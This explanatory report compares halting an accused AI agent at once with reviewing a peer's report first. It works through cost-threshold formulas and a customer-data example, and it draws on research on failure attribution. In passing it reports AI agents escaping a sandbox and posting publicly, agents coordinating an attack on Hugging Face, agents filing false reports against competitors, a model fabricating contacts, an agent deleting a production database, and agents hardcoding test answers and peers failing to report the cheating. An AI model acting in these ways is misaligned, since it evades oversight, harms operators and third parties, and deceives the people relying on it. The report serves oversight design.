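# Halting an Accused AI Agent at Once or Reviewing the Report First

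## What can be done when one AI agent reports another?

A peer report is one AI agent's claim to the system's operator that another agent has broken a rule. The operator has to respond before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Under a halt-first rule, the system stops the accused agent as soon as the report arrives, and someone judges the report afterwards. Under a review-first rule, the accused agent keeps working until someone has judged the report. Halting first stops some agents that did nothing wrong, and an agent that gains from a rival's absence can exploit the rule by reporting that rival. Reviewing first gives an agent that is breaking a rule time to finish doing so.

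### How agents come to see each other's work

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can act on its own by using tools. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent, which reads files, writes code and runs tests before it reports back to the user. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and then repeats the process. Software around the model, called the "harness", turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. An operator can therefore stop an agent without the model's cooperation by switching off the step that turns text into action.

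An organization can end up with several agents because its departments automate their work separately, and then the work overlaps. For example, an agent that processes new hires needs another to set up computer accounts and a third to set up payroll. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. When the same group consulted companies for the 2026 report, deliberate links between agents were still rare. Agents working for different people mostly came into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, although some coding products started several worker agents at once on parts of one job.

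AI agents can also come into contact where nobody intended it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. But they could all install software from the same internal package store, which did not separate its users. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents noticed traces of one another in the store and turned it into a message board. Within five days roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

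Three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and had to give much of the work to AI agents they called often unreliable. Everyday supervisors face a milder version of this problem. When people must approve a fast stream of agent actions, they get tired, start to trust the output and stop checking it, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. A fellow agent has one advantage because it has to open the shared file anyway to do its own job.

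An agent that notices a peer's misconduct may not report it. Ozer and colleagues put three agents of the same model in a team chat with a scripted fourth member. In a third of the teams, the fourth member announced that it had cheated on a broken coding test by writing the expected answer straight into its code. In those teams, 29.0% of the agents mentioned the cheating in their final report when nobody monitored the chat, and 31.0% did when the instructions said that a human auditor read it. The rate was about 87 to 97% for Anthropic's Claude models and between 0 and 20% for the others. These agents had no special channel for reports and had heard an open confession, so the figures do not measure how often agents catch misconduct that a peer conceals. They do suggest that an operator who doesn't know which models are on a team should infer little from the absence of a report.

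Some agents report others without being told to. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites work by Paglieri and colleagues on large swarms of research agents. In that work, exploits spread through shared infrastructure, while other agents began whistleblowing and enforcing norms on their own.

### The running example: a coding agent and the customer table

Suppose a company has several coding agents working in one codebase. One agent is moving the billing system to a new database. A second agent, which is repairing tests, finds a script by the first that copies names, addresses and payment histories from the customer table to a storage folder outside the billing system. A company rule forbids agents to copy customer data out of that system without an engineer's approval, so the second agent files a peer report. The second agent is then the reporter, and the first is the accused agent.

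The script copies 500 records a minute from a table of 60,000. It has been running for ten minutes by the time of the report, so 5,000 records are in the folder.

These facts have two possible explanations, and the script looks the same under both. In the first, the folder belongs to an outside service and nobody approved the copy, so the accused agent is a violator, meaning an agent that has broken the rule, whether or not anyone reports it. In the second, the folder belongs to the company, and an engineer approved the copy that morning as a backup in case the move went wrong. The reporter cannot open the ticket that records the approval.

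An agent can break a rule without meaning any harm. Reid and colleagues describe agents that let one client's data appear in work for another, because developers train most models on conversations with a single user and the models do not reliably track who is allowed to see what.

### From report to decision

The case starts with an observation, here a script and a destination. The reporting agent then makes a claim based on it and sends the claim, perhaps in its final report, in a message to a supervisor, or through a hotline for agents. The claim has to identify the accused agent, which is harder than with human colleagues because a company may run many copies of one model under one shared account. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy an identifier and logging each copy's actions and messages. Without these, the operator may know that "a coding agent" took the data but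 not which one to stop.

The two rules differ in the first response to the report. Under the halt-first rule, the system stops the accused agent within seconds and the folder stays at 5,000 records, while under the review-first rule the copying continues. No human needs to be involved at this point. Engineers use the term circuit breaker for an automated halt triggered by crossing some threshold, and a halt-first rule amounts to a circuit breaker triggered by another agent's report.

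Then a reviewer, who may be a human or a trusted system, decides whether the report is true. In the example, the reviewer reads the logs, looks up who owns the folder and searches for an approval. The review time runs from the report to the decision. If it is one hour and the accused agent is a violator, another 30,000 records leave under the review-first rule, for a total of 35,000. If the accused agent is innocent, the halt-first rule leaves the billing system half moved for an hour, with some customers in the old database and some in the new.

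The one-hour review time is only an assumption, and the actual time depends on how many other reports are waiting. Reid and colleagues advise operators to set a maximum load for each reviewer, and to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. A backlog prolongs every wrongful halt if the operator halts accused agents at once, and gives every real violator more time to keep working if the operator reviews reports first.

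The case ends when the reviewer decides whether the report is true. If the reviewer finds it true, the operator can remove the accused agent, or repair it and put it back to work. If the reviewer finds it false, a halted agent resumes where it stopped, while an agent under the review-first rule may have kept working throughout the review. A false report is any report against an agent that did not break the rule it was accused of breaking. It may be a lie or an honest mistake like the one in the backup story.

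Both rules can be described by an evidence threshold, the probability of a violation above which the operator uses a given response. A strict halt-first rule sets the threshold for a halt so low that any report meets it. A review-first rule allows a halt only once the reviewer is as sure as a final decision requires. The operator can also set the threshold anywhere in the wide range between these two.

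### Halt, removal and restriction

A halt stops an agent's actions and tool access, and the operator can undo it. The agent's files and working notes stay in place, so it can resume later. But the operator can't recover the lost hour by restarting the agent, or the 5,000 records by halting it. Reid and colleagues also warn that any helper agents it has started can keep running unseen after their supervisor stops, unless the shutdown signal reaches them too. In the example, halting the accused agent would achieve nothing if its copying script kept running.

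Removal takes an agent out of the system permanently. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates agents competing in settings such as social media marketing, where a removed agent earns nothing in later rounds. The simplest mechanism in the paper removes an agent as soon as any other agent reports it. This is harsher than halting the agent first and then reviewing the report, because no review follows and an innocent agent never returns. A system that only halts agents would therefore not necessarily harm innocent ones as much.

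A removal outside the laboratory took far longer. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people, and four agents spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The operator eventually banned o3 after months of such fabrications. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy but note that it came after the damage and covered only the operator's own platform.

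A restriction takes away part of what the agent can do but lets it keep working. The company could cut the accused agent's access to the customer table and outside storage while letting it continue to edit code. Revoking tool access can thus be a restriction or a halt, depending on how much the operator revokes.

### The four outcomes

The accused agent either broke the rule or did not, and the system either halts it or does not. Applied to the example during the hour of review, that gives four outcomes:

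| | The system halts the accused agent | The accused agent keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| **Violator** | True positive: the copying stops at 5,000 records | False negative: the copying reaches 35,000 records |
| **Innocent** | False positive: the billing system stays half moved for an hour | True negative: the approved backup and the move continue |

Ye and Steinhardt call the removal of a bad agent a true positive and the removal of a good agent a false positive. A false report becomes a false positive only when the system acts on it. Under the review-first rule, a competent reviewer can reject a false report before it affects the accused agent.

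Until the review is over, a halt-first rule puts every accused agent in the middle column, and a review-first rule puts every one in the right-hand column. Neither rule distinguishes violators from innocent agents. The operator is choosing which mistake to accept during the review, and the better choice depends on how often reports are true and how much harm each mistake does. The table leaves out violators that nobody reports, and there could be many of them if most models report as rarely as some of those in the team-chat experiment.

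### The best case for each rule

The case for halting first is that an innocent agent can go back to work in an hour, while customer records that have reached another company may never be recovered. Reid and colleagues make the general point that once data has left an organisation, the organisation cannot reverse the transfer on its own, and its remaining remedies, such as contracts and courts, work at human or legal speed. Agents work much faster. Even a rather doubtful report may therefore justify a halt when the possible harm is large and permanent and the pause is short.

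One argument for reviewing first is that a report proves little. The reporter in the example is honest and careful, but in the backup story it is wrong because it cannot open the ticket that contains the key fact. Other reporters will be less honest. Ye and Steinhardt found that some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to do it. If every report triggers a halt, any agent can shut down any other by reporting it. Such a rule can also lead to a report cascade, in which one report or halt provokes further reports and halts, and the company may lose the use of far more than one coding agent.

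## When does halting the accused agent first cost less than waiting?

Halting first does less harm than waiting when, given how likely the report is to be true, the expected harm from a violator during the review is greater than the expected harm from stopping an innocent agent. The operator needs to estimate both harms. The harm from a wrongful halt is easy to underestimate because the idle time is often the smallest part of it.

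### What a false positive costs

The most obvious loss from halting an agent is the work it would have done. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used METR's data to estimate what an AI agent costs for software work that would take a human engineer an hour. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40, compared with about $120 for the engineer, but OpenAI's o3 reached $350 on tasks at the limit of its ability. Ord suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were too high, and Redwood Research disputed his conclusion that hourly costs are rising in a post. A company doesn't pay these costs while an agent is halted, but it loses the value of the work the agent would have finished, which may be close to nothing overnight and considerable on the day of a product launch.

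Other agents may be unable to work without the accused one. In the billing example, the agent that repairs tests can't check its repairs against a half-moved database. A mistaken suspension in May 2026 blocked far more than that. Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a platform where other companies run their software, as part of an automated action against many accounts, according to Khanduri and De Arkland in Railway's incident report. Some of the software ran on machines outside Google and kept running all night, but customers could not reach it (webhosting.today, 2026). InfoQ (2026) quotes a customer that moved to another cloud provider in response, so part of Railway's loss continued after the outage ended.

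Someone then has to get the halted agent going again. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of continuing after a failure: restarting the task, resuming it, and rolling back to the start of the interrupted turn. The best variant of rollback used on average 6.5% more energy per successful goal than the most energy-efficient method for each kind of failure. The corresponding variants of resuming and restarting used 15.2% and 18.7% more. These increases are modest, but they don't include the time of an engineer who may have to supervise the recovery.

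An interrupted agent may also do worse work afterwards. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) paired agents with a small model that acted as a critic. When the critic predicted failure, it could undo the agent's last action and make it try again. On a question-answering test, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, so poor prediction doesn't explain the drop. Undoing an action is a smaller interruption than a halt, but the result suggests that an operator should test how each model responds to interruption before assuming that it will work as well after a halt.

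Halting an agent in the middle of a task can itself do damage. If the accused agent has moved a customer's subscription to the new database but not the customer's last payment, the billing system charges that customer twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls the effects that an abandoned task leaves behind "uncompensated residue". Compensation here means an action that cancels an earlier one, as a refund cancels a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that systems that ask a language model to work out the compensation inherit the model's errors. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that stores the inputs and outputs of each step, so that it can reverse the step even when the original agent is unavailable, as a halted agent would be.

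Such preparation can make a large difference. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated retail tasks and made 30% of their tool calls fail. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it without leftover or duplicate effects. Their own system, which retries failed calls and reverses unfinished work, succeeded on 57% of tasks, while six alternatives succeeded on 0 to 7%. A simpler method that restores a saved state did about as well as their system, at 53%. The researchers chose the failure rate to stress the systems, and a halt is a single interruption, so one halt should usually do less damage.

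Someone has to read the logs and judge the report under either rule, so only the extra reviewer time a halt requires counts against it. A halt adds the work of checking what the agent left unfinished. It also makes the case urgent, which adds to the risk of oversight saturation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely, though plans may simply need more correction.

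### When harm grows steadily

Let p be the probability that the report is true. It depends on the reporter and the evidence, but we assume for now that the operator knows it. A violator does h dollars of harm per hour it works. An idle innocent agent costs c dollars an hour, restarting it costs nothing, and the review takes T hours.

If the operator waits, the company loses hT when the accused agent is a violator and nothing when it is innocent. The average loss is phT. If the operator halts the agent, the company loses cT when the agent is innocent and nothing when it is a violator, which gives an average loss of (1 − p)cT. Halting first is cheaper when

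phT > (1 − p)cT

The review time T appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p > c / (c + h)

With c = $200 and h = $2,000, the threshold is 200/2,200, or 9.1%. At that probability, ten of every eleven accused agents are innocent and the two rules cost the same. A longer review raises the cost of both mistakes in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which rule costs less. If the company also counts the useful work that a halted violator would have done, halting first costs less when p > c/h, which raises the threshold to 10%.

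Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with setting the threshold probability for treatment at 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and the harm is what a patient without the disease suffers from it. Substituting hT for the benefit and cT for the harm gives c/(c + h). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that a doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

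Vasudev and colleagues derived a condition of the same form for intervening in a running agent: p > d/(r + d). Here p is the share of tasks the agent would fail if left alone, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. For one model on simulated household tasks, a pilot of 50 tasks gave estimates of about 12% for r and 56% for d, and so a threshold of about 82%. The model failed about 89% of the tasks on its own, so the condition predicted a small gain. The best result in the full test was a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The threshold was far above 9.1% because the intervention rescued few failing runs and ruined over half of the successful ones.

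In the billing example, the accused agent copies 30,000 records an hour, so h = $2,000 works out to about seven cents a record. At a dollar a record, the threshold would be 0.7%. The harm also stops growing when the script reaches the end of the table, an hour and fifty minutes after the report, but the cost of a wrongful halt keeps growing. If the review runs longer than that, its length no longer cancels out of the threshold, which would be about 30% at eight hours.

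### When harm comes at the end

Some violations do all their harm at a single moment. Suppose the accused agent is packing the customer table into a single file, which it will send to an outside service once complete. Stopping it a minute before it sends the file prevents as much harm as stopping it at the start.

Let H be the harm when the violator finishes, and let it finish at a rate of λ per hour. This means that it is equally likely to finish in any given minute, provided that it hasn't finished already. With λ = 0.5, it takes two hours on average. The probability that it finishes during a review of T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). Restarting an agent after a wrongful halt now costs R. Halting first is cheaper when

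pH(1 − e^(−λT)) > (1 − p)(cT + R)

and solving for p gives the threshold

(cT + R) / (cT + R + H(1 − e^(−λT)))

In this example, H = $100,000, λ = 0.5, c = $200 and R = $500. At Ord's figure, R would pay for about four hours of an engineer's time.

| Review time | Chance that a violator finishes | Average harm if the agent is a violator | Cost of halting an innocent agent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
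| 0.1 hours | 4.9% | $4,877 | $520 | 9.6% |
| 2 hours | 63.2% | $63,212 | $900 | 1.4% |
| 24 hours | over 99.9% | $99,999 | $5,300 | 5.0% |
| 100 hours | over 99.9% | $100,000 | $20,500 | 17.0% |

The threshold falls at first as the review gets longer, because the operator pays for the restart however short the halt is. A violator has little chance to finish during a six-minute review, so the halt prevents little harm, but a wrongful halt still costs $500 plus a few minutes of lost work. With longer reviews, the chance that a violator finishes grows much faster than the cost of an idle agent. The threshold is lowest, about 1.4%, when the review takes around two and a half hours.

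After that the threshold rises, because the violator can do its harm only once. A day into the review it has almost certainly done so, and waiting longer adds almost no harm, while keeping an innocent agent halted still costs $200 an hour. If restarting were free, the threshold would start at 0.4% for a very short review and rise with the length of the review. A cheap restart therefore matters most to an operator with fast reviewers. An operator whose cases take days gains more from shortening reviews.

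### What happens when the assumptions change

Both formulas use invented prices. The next table changes one assumption at a time for a two-hour review and keeps the others fixed.

| Changed assumption | Threshold, steady harm | Threshold, harm at the end | Rule it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 1.4% | |
| The harm is ten times larger | 1.0% | 0.14% | Halt first |
| The company can undo 90% of the harm afterwards | 50% | 12.5% | Review first |
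| A halt prevents only half of the harm | 16.7% | 2.8% | Review first |
| Restarting costs $5,000 | 57.4% | 7.9% | Review first |
| Four other agents stand idle as well | 33.3% | 3.8% | Review first |
| An innocent agent stays stopped for 18 hours after the review | 50% | 6.6% | Review first |

With $100,000 at stake, the threshold stays below 13% in every row, so an operator can be quite wrong about the other costs and still choose the right rule. Where harm is steady and moderate, the threshold ranges from 1% to 57%, so a bad guess can easily lead to the wrong rule. There isn't much published data to improve the guess. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, examined 27 works on recovery and found that none reported how often recovery succeeds, how much an agent loses or what recovery costs. An operator could collect these figures by halting its own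 agents as a test and timing their return.

Setting a price also involves a value judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original medical rule weighs the harm of treatment and the harm of disease equally, though patients often do not. An operator who considers a dollar lost to a wrongful halt twice as bad as a dollar lost to a violator should double c, which raises the steady-harm threshold to 16.7%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If p is the probability that an agent broke the rule, H must be the average harm across all agents that break it, including those whose violations turn out to be harmless.

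In both formulas, harm means the harm that a halt would prevent, which can be far less than the harm a violator does. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) showed how much this distinction matters by replaying simulated household tasks up to a chosen point and then trying several continuations: leaving the agent alone, handing over to an expert, or giving up. Among the cases that a predictor rated most likely to fail, handing over was best in 46%, and giving up was best in 48% because many tasks were already beyond rescue. On new tasks, a controller trained on the effects of intervening handed over less often than one that relied on predicted failure (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

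A true report can also come too late. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database and all backups of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Neither rule could have limited the deletion unless a peer had noticed and reported it within those nine seconds. Halting the agent afterwards might still prevent a second mistake, but the operator should count only that as the benefit of halting.

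Waiting can be better than halting first when a restart is much more disruptive than a failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and reset it when they predict that it will fail. They counted a reset as equal to ten typical successful attempts, while a failure wasted only the time until the attempt ran out. Under those assumptions, even a monitor that spotted every failure immediately would break even only if it interrupted no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Given how often the robots failed, this implies an evidence threshold of about 85%. One real monitor interrupted about 7% of the good attempts, so its alarms wasted more than they saved.

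The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the same alarms trigger a scripted recovery move instead of a full reset, which cut the extra burden by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly beat leaving the strongest robots alone. Anthropic designed its coding agent on a similar principle. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Ending the session after every such error would badly disrupt long tasks, so the agent is given the reason for the block and looks for another way, which usually takes one retry. The system stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

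When other agents depend on the accused one, a wrongful halt does more harm, but waiting can do more harm too. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* compares this second risk to a database error in which one program reads a value that another later withdraws. If the accused agent is writing false payment histories into the new database, every agent that reads them will build on the error, and the company will have to undo their work as well. The table's row for idle agents assumes that a violator does the same harm however many agents depend on it. An operator should relax that assumption when other agents directly use the accused agent's output.

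A halt can also last much longer than the review, and halting first does little harm only if a cleared agent is restarted promptly. TechRadar reports that Google restored Railway's account nine minutes after the problems began, but Khanduri and De Arkland's timeline shows the incident ending more than nine hours later. A wrongful halt of one coding agent should be easier to reverse than the suspension of a whole platform. But a halt may also drag on because the operator is repairing something. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks over signs of misalignment, and kept a larger training run on hold while it put new safeguards in place. An operator that suspects a general fault in its agents may be just as reluctant to restart one that the reviewer has cleared.

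### Harm that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm is the strongest reason to halt first, since a short pause does little harm compared with losing customer data that nobody can recover. Disclosure can quickly become permanent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It found a way out of its restricted environment and proposed its changes on a public code site. OpenAI soon closed the proposal, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this pattern "phantom compensation", in which the undo succeeds but an outside consequence of the original action survives. Here, rivals learned only a training technique, but customer payment histories would spread in the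 same way.

If H is large enough, the argument justifies halting almost any accused agent. With an H of $10 million in the two-hour case, the threshold would be about one in 7,000, which almost any report would meet, and the operator would accept some 7,000 wrongful halts to stop one violator. Since the threshold falls as the alleged harm grows, a dishonest reporter would do best to allege something catastrophic. An operator should therefore estimate H itself, based on what the accused agent has access to, rather than take the figure from the report.

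Halts have permanent effects too. Railway lost at least one customer, and a payment run that stops halfway on the last day of the month may put the company in breach of a contract. Some harm that looks permanent can be reversed. The chief executive of Railway, which also hosted PocketOS's database, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS still had its 30-hour outage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before a changed agent goes into service and controlling them more strictly. The operator then doesn't have to guess which actions are irreversible while a report is waiting.

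If the operator has made such a list, it can hold those actions back and let the rest of the work continue. Mohammadi and colleagues' system lets an agent reserve a hotel immediately, because it can cancel the booking later, but holds the confirmation email until the whole task has passed its checks. In a test, the system sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not. With a similar hold on exports, the accused agent could keep moving the billing system during the review while the customer file stayed inside the company. Waiting would then be much less risky, and the threshold for a full halt would rise. But the hold covers only actions that someone has labelled irreversible, which might not include running a script that looks like an ordinary backup.

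## How well can AI agents and reviewers tell who is at fault?

Whether to halt an accused agent depends on p, the probability that the report is true. So far we have assumed that the operator knows p, but in practice the operator has to estimate it from how often agents and reviewers blame the right agent. In recent experiments, language models that read the full log of a job that went wrong by itself usually named the responsible agent in about half to two thirds of cases. These experiments start from a job that is known to have gone wrong, while an operator who has just received a peer report doesn't yet know whether anything did.

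### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The benchmark tests whether a model can identify both from the log.

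The agent whose output looks wrong may only have passed on someone else's mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. A peer that saw only the answer could easily have blamed whichever agent wrote it down. In the billing example, an agent that writes false payment histories into the new database may have copied them from another agent's file.

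Guo and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on 1,228 failed runs, all using the same underlying model. The simplest method gives the model the whole log and asks it to pick the decisive step. Their own method first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, and then picks a step from the whole log. The runs came from Who&When and *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then injecting an error. The table gives the range from the worst method to the best.

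| Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failures, hand-built system (Magentic-One) | 48–64% | 21–31% |
| Natural failures, systems generated by an algorithm | 56–67% | 37–54% |
| Injected errors, Magentic-One | 75–84% | 69–81% |
| Injected errors, a system of debating agents | 40–60% | 34–57% |
| Injected errors, a pipeline of agents | 30–65% | 30–65% |

Guo and colleagues' method found the right step at least as often as any other method in all five groups. Checking how agents used their information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four groups where the researchers measured it separately. The model costs for all 1,228 runs were about $1.90, low enough to get a first automated opinion on every report, though that opinion is often wrong.

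Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong, at least for natural failures. An operator can halt an agent knowing only its name, but a reviewer deciding whether it broke a rule also needs to know the step. The best method identified the step correctly in only 31% of the natural failures from Magentic-One. Longer logs may also make the agent harder to identify. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two methods that rely on the team's structure named the right agent less often on some of the longer logs.

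### What the scores hide

Two rows of the table come from the same system, Magentic-One, and the methods did far better on its injected errors than on its natural ones. The tasks also differ, but part of the gap may come from traces left by the injection. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing it with other steps. On 311 runs of a text-game agent from *Who&When Pro*, the classifier picked the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked it 58.8% of the time.

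On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Operators deal with natural failures, so scores on injected errors are a poor guide to how well a reviewer will do in practice.

Training a model as a reviewer can make this worse. Xu and Gao trained two small open models on the labels from the text-game runs, and both scored nearly 100%. In almost all of those runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error because of how the experimenters had resumed the run. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. Trained reviewers aren't necessarily that fragile. *AgenTracer* describes a small model that learned partly from injected faults and still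 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18% on Who&When, where the failures are natural. But a company that trains a reviewer should test it on failures from its own logs before letting it halt an agent.

Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. In a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent in the conversation. When partly correct answers earned credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and the rule scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the rule scored 1.5%. An operator that halts agents should look at the exact score, because every innocent agent it halts is a loss.

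Some apparent errors in assigning blame are disagreements. If the accused agent in the billing example exported data to the wrong folder because another agent gave it an outdated address, one reviewer could reasonably blame the accused agent and another reviewer the other agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has no single right culprit, and finds that models do much better when researchers sample several answers and compare them with a range of human opinions. Having several plausible answers is useful for repairing a system but helps less when the operator has to choose one agent to stop.

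The benchmarks in the table also leave out the most common situation, in which nothing is wrong. They contain only failed runs, so the models never had to say that there was no fault. The accused agent in the backup story did nothing wrong, but a method that always names a culprit would still have blamed someone.

### Asking the agents themselves

An outside model has to understand the whole log, while each agent in a team already has the context for its own part. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team could use that context to identify what was at fault in its own session. First, a separate model lists every component that might have failed, including software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews the session privately and notes anything suspicious about itself or the others. The agents read one another's notes and question one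 another. Finally, each agent casts a secret vote for one component, several or none, and the votes are counted to reach a verdict.

On 121 logs from Who&When, the full protocol found the culprit in 57.9% of cases with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 53.7% with GPT-OSS 120B and 50.4% with the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. A single model that read the whole log found it in 30.6%, 40.5% and 36.4%, respectively. These single-model results are poor, because most of the teams had three agents and a random pick would be right about 36% of the time. An answer that named two agents counted as wrong, which may explain why one model did worse than guessing. The protocol's tally also received the true number of culprits, which no operator would know. Both details may make the protocol look better than it is.

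The researchers then removed parts of the protocol to see which ones helped. The clearest results come from a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. There were 102 sessions per model, each with one injected fault.

| Who decides | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model reads the log | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents vote straight from the log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
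| Agents write private notes, then vote | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Agents also read one another's notes | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Agents also question one another | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Writing private notes helped the agents identify the culprit, but sharing those notes made them much less accurate. In the trading sessions, a data feed supplied financial results from after the simulated date, which had nothing to do with the fault. Most agents mentioned this in their notes. When they voted without seeing each other's notes, they usually named the component whose problem they considered most serious, which was the real culprit. After reading that many colleagues suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes. Many still named the real culprit, but the analyst now received at least as many votes. With DeepSeek, all twelve agents cast the same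 vote in 55% of the sessions when notes were shared, up from none when they were private.

Questioning one another broke up this agreement but did not restore the earlier accuracy. It was also the most expensive part. On the trading sessions, the full protocol used about 80 to 110 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for) as the single model. A shorter version, with only private notes and a vote, used about 5 to 23 times as many as the single model across the tests where the researchers recorded the whole cost. It beat the single model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, significantly in eight.

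An operator can use the idea without adopting the whole protocol. When the report about the export script arrives, the operator could ask two other agents that have worked with the billing code what they noticed, without mentioning the report. If all three agents reach the same conclusion separately, that is better evidence than if the other two had read the first one's complaint. Agreement based on the complaint would look the same to the operator and could start a report cascade.

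A single peer's vote is much less accurate than the tally. On Who&When, only 18 to 21% of individual votes after private notes named exactly the right culprit, while the tally was right in about half of the cases. Many of the other votes named nobody. A peer report is more like a vote that names somebody, and those votes were right more often. In the trading sessions, GPT-OSS 20B accused someone in 45% of its votes and was exactly right in 31% of them, so about seven in ten accusations were correct. But every session contained a fault, and the share of correct accusations would be lower among agents that mostly follow the rules. The agents in this experiment also gained nothing by accusing anyone, unlike the competitors that filed false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

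Most of these faults were errors of judgement or false information, and the one closest to deliberate sabotage was the hardest to find. In that case, a trading agent assigned to argue for an investment appeared to do so while undermining the argument. The full protocol caught it three times across three models and 51 sessions. If peers and reviewers miss a violator that appears to be doing its job, the operator can learn little about the number of violators from a low rate of confirmed reports.

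### Why the accused agent's answer proves little

Reviewers can ask the accused agent, but a denial doesn't help much, since an innocent agent and a violator with something to hide would both deny the charge. A confession is not conclusive either, because language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them and sometimes confess to things they did not do.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents respond wrongly when correct work is blamed for a later problem. Each of their 365 tasks, drawn from six fields of work, began with correct work that the agent had either just done and checked or taken over along with saved evidence supporting it. A message, file or project note then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The facts that would have refuted the accusation were in outside systems that the agent could not open, so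 the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The files show that someone approved the certificate and that no replacement exists. Only the certificate provider's dashboard could show whether the certificate caused the error. If an agent removes the certificate, the site loses its secure connection.

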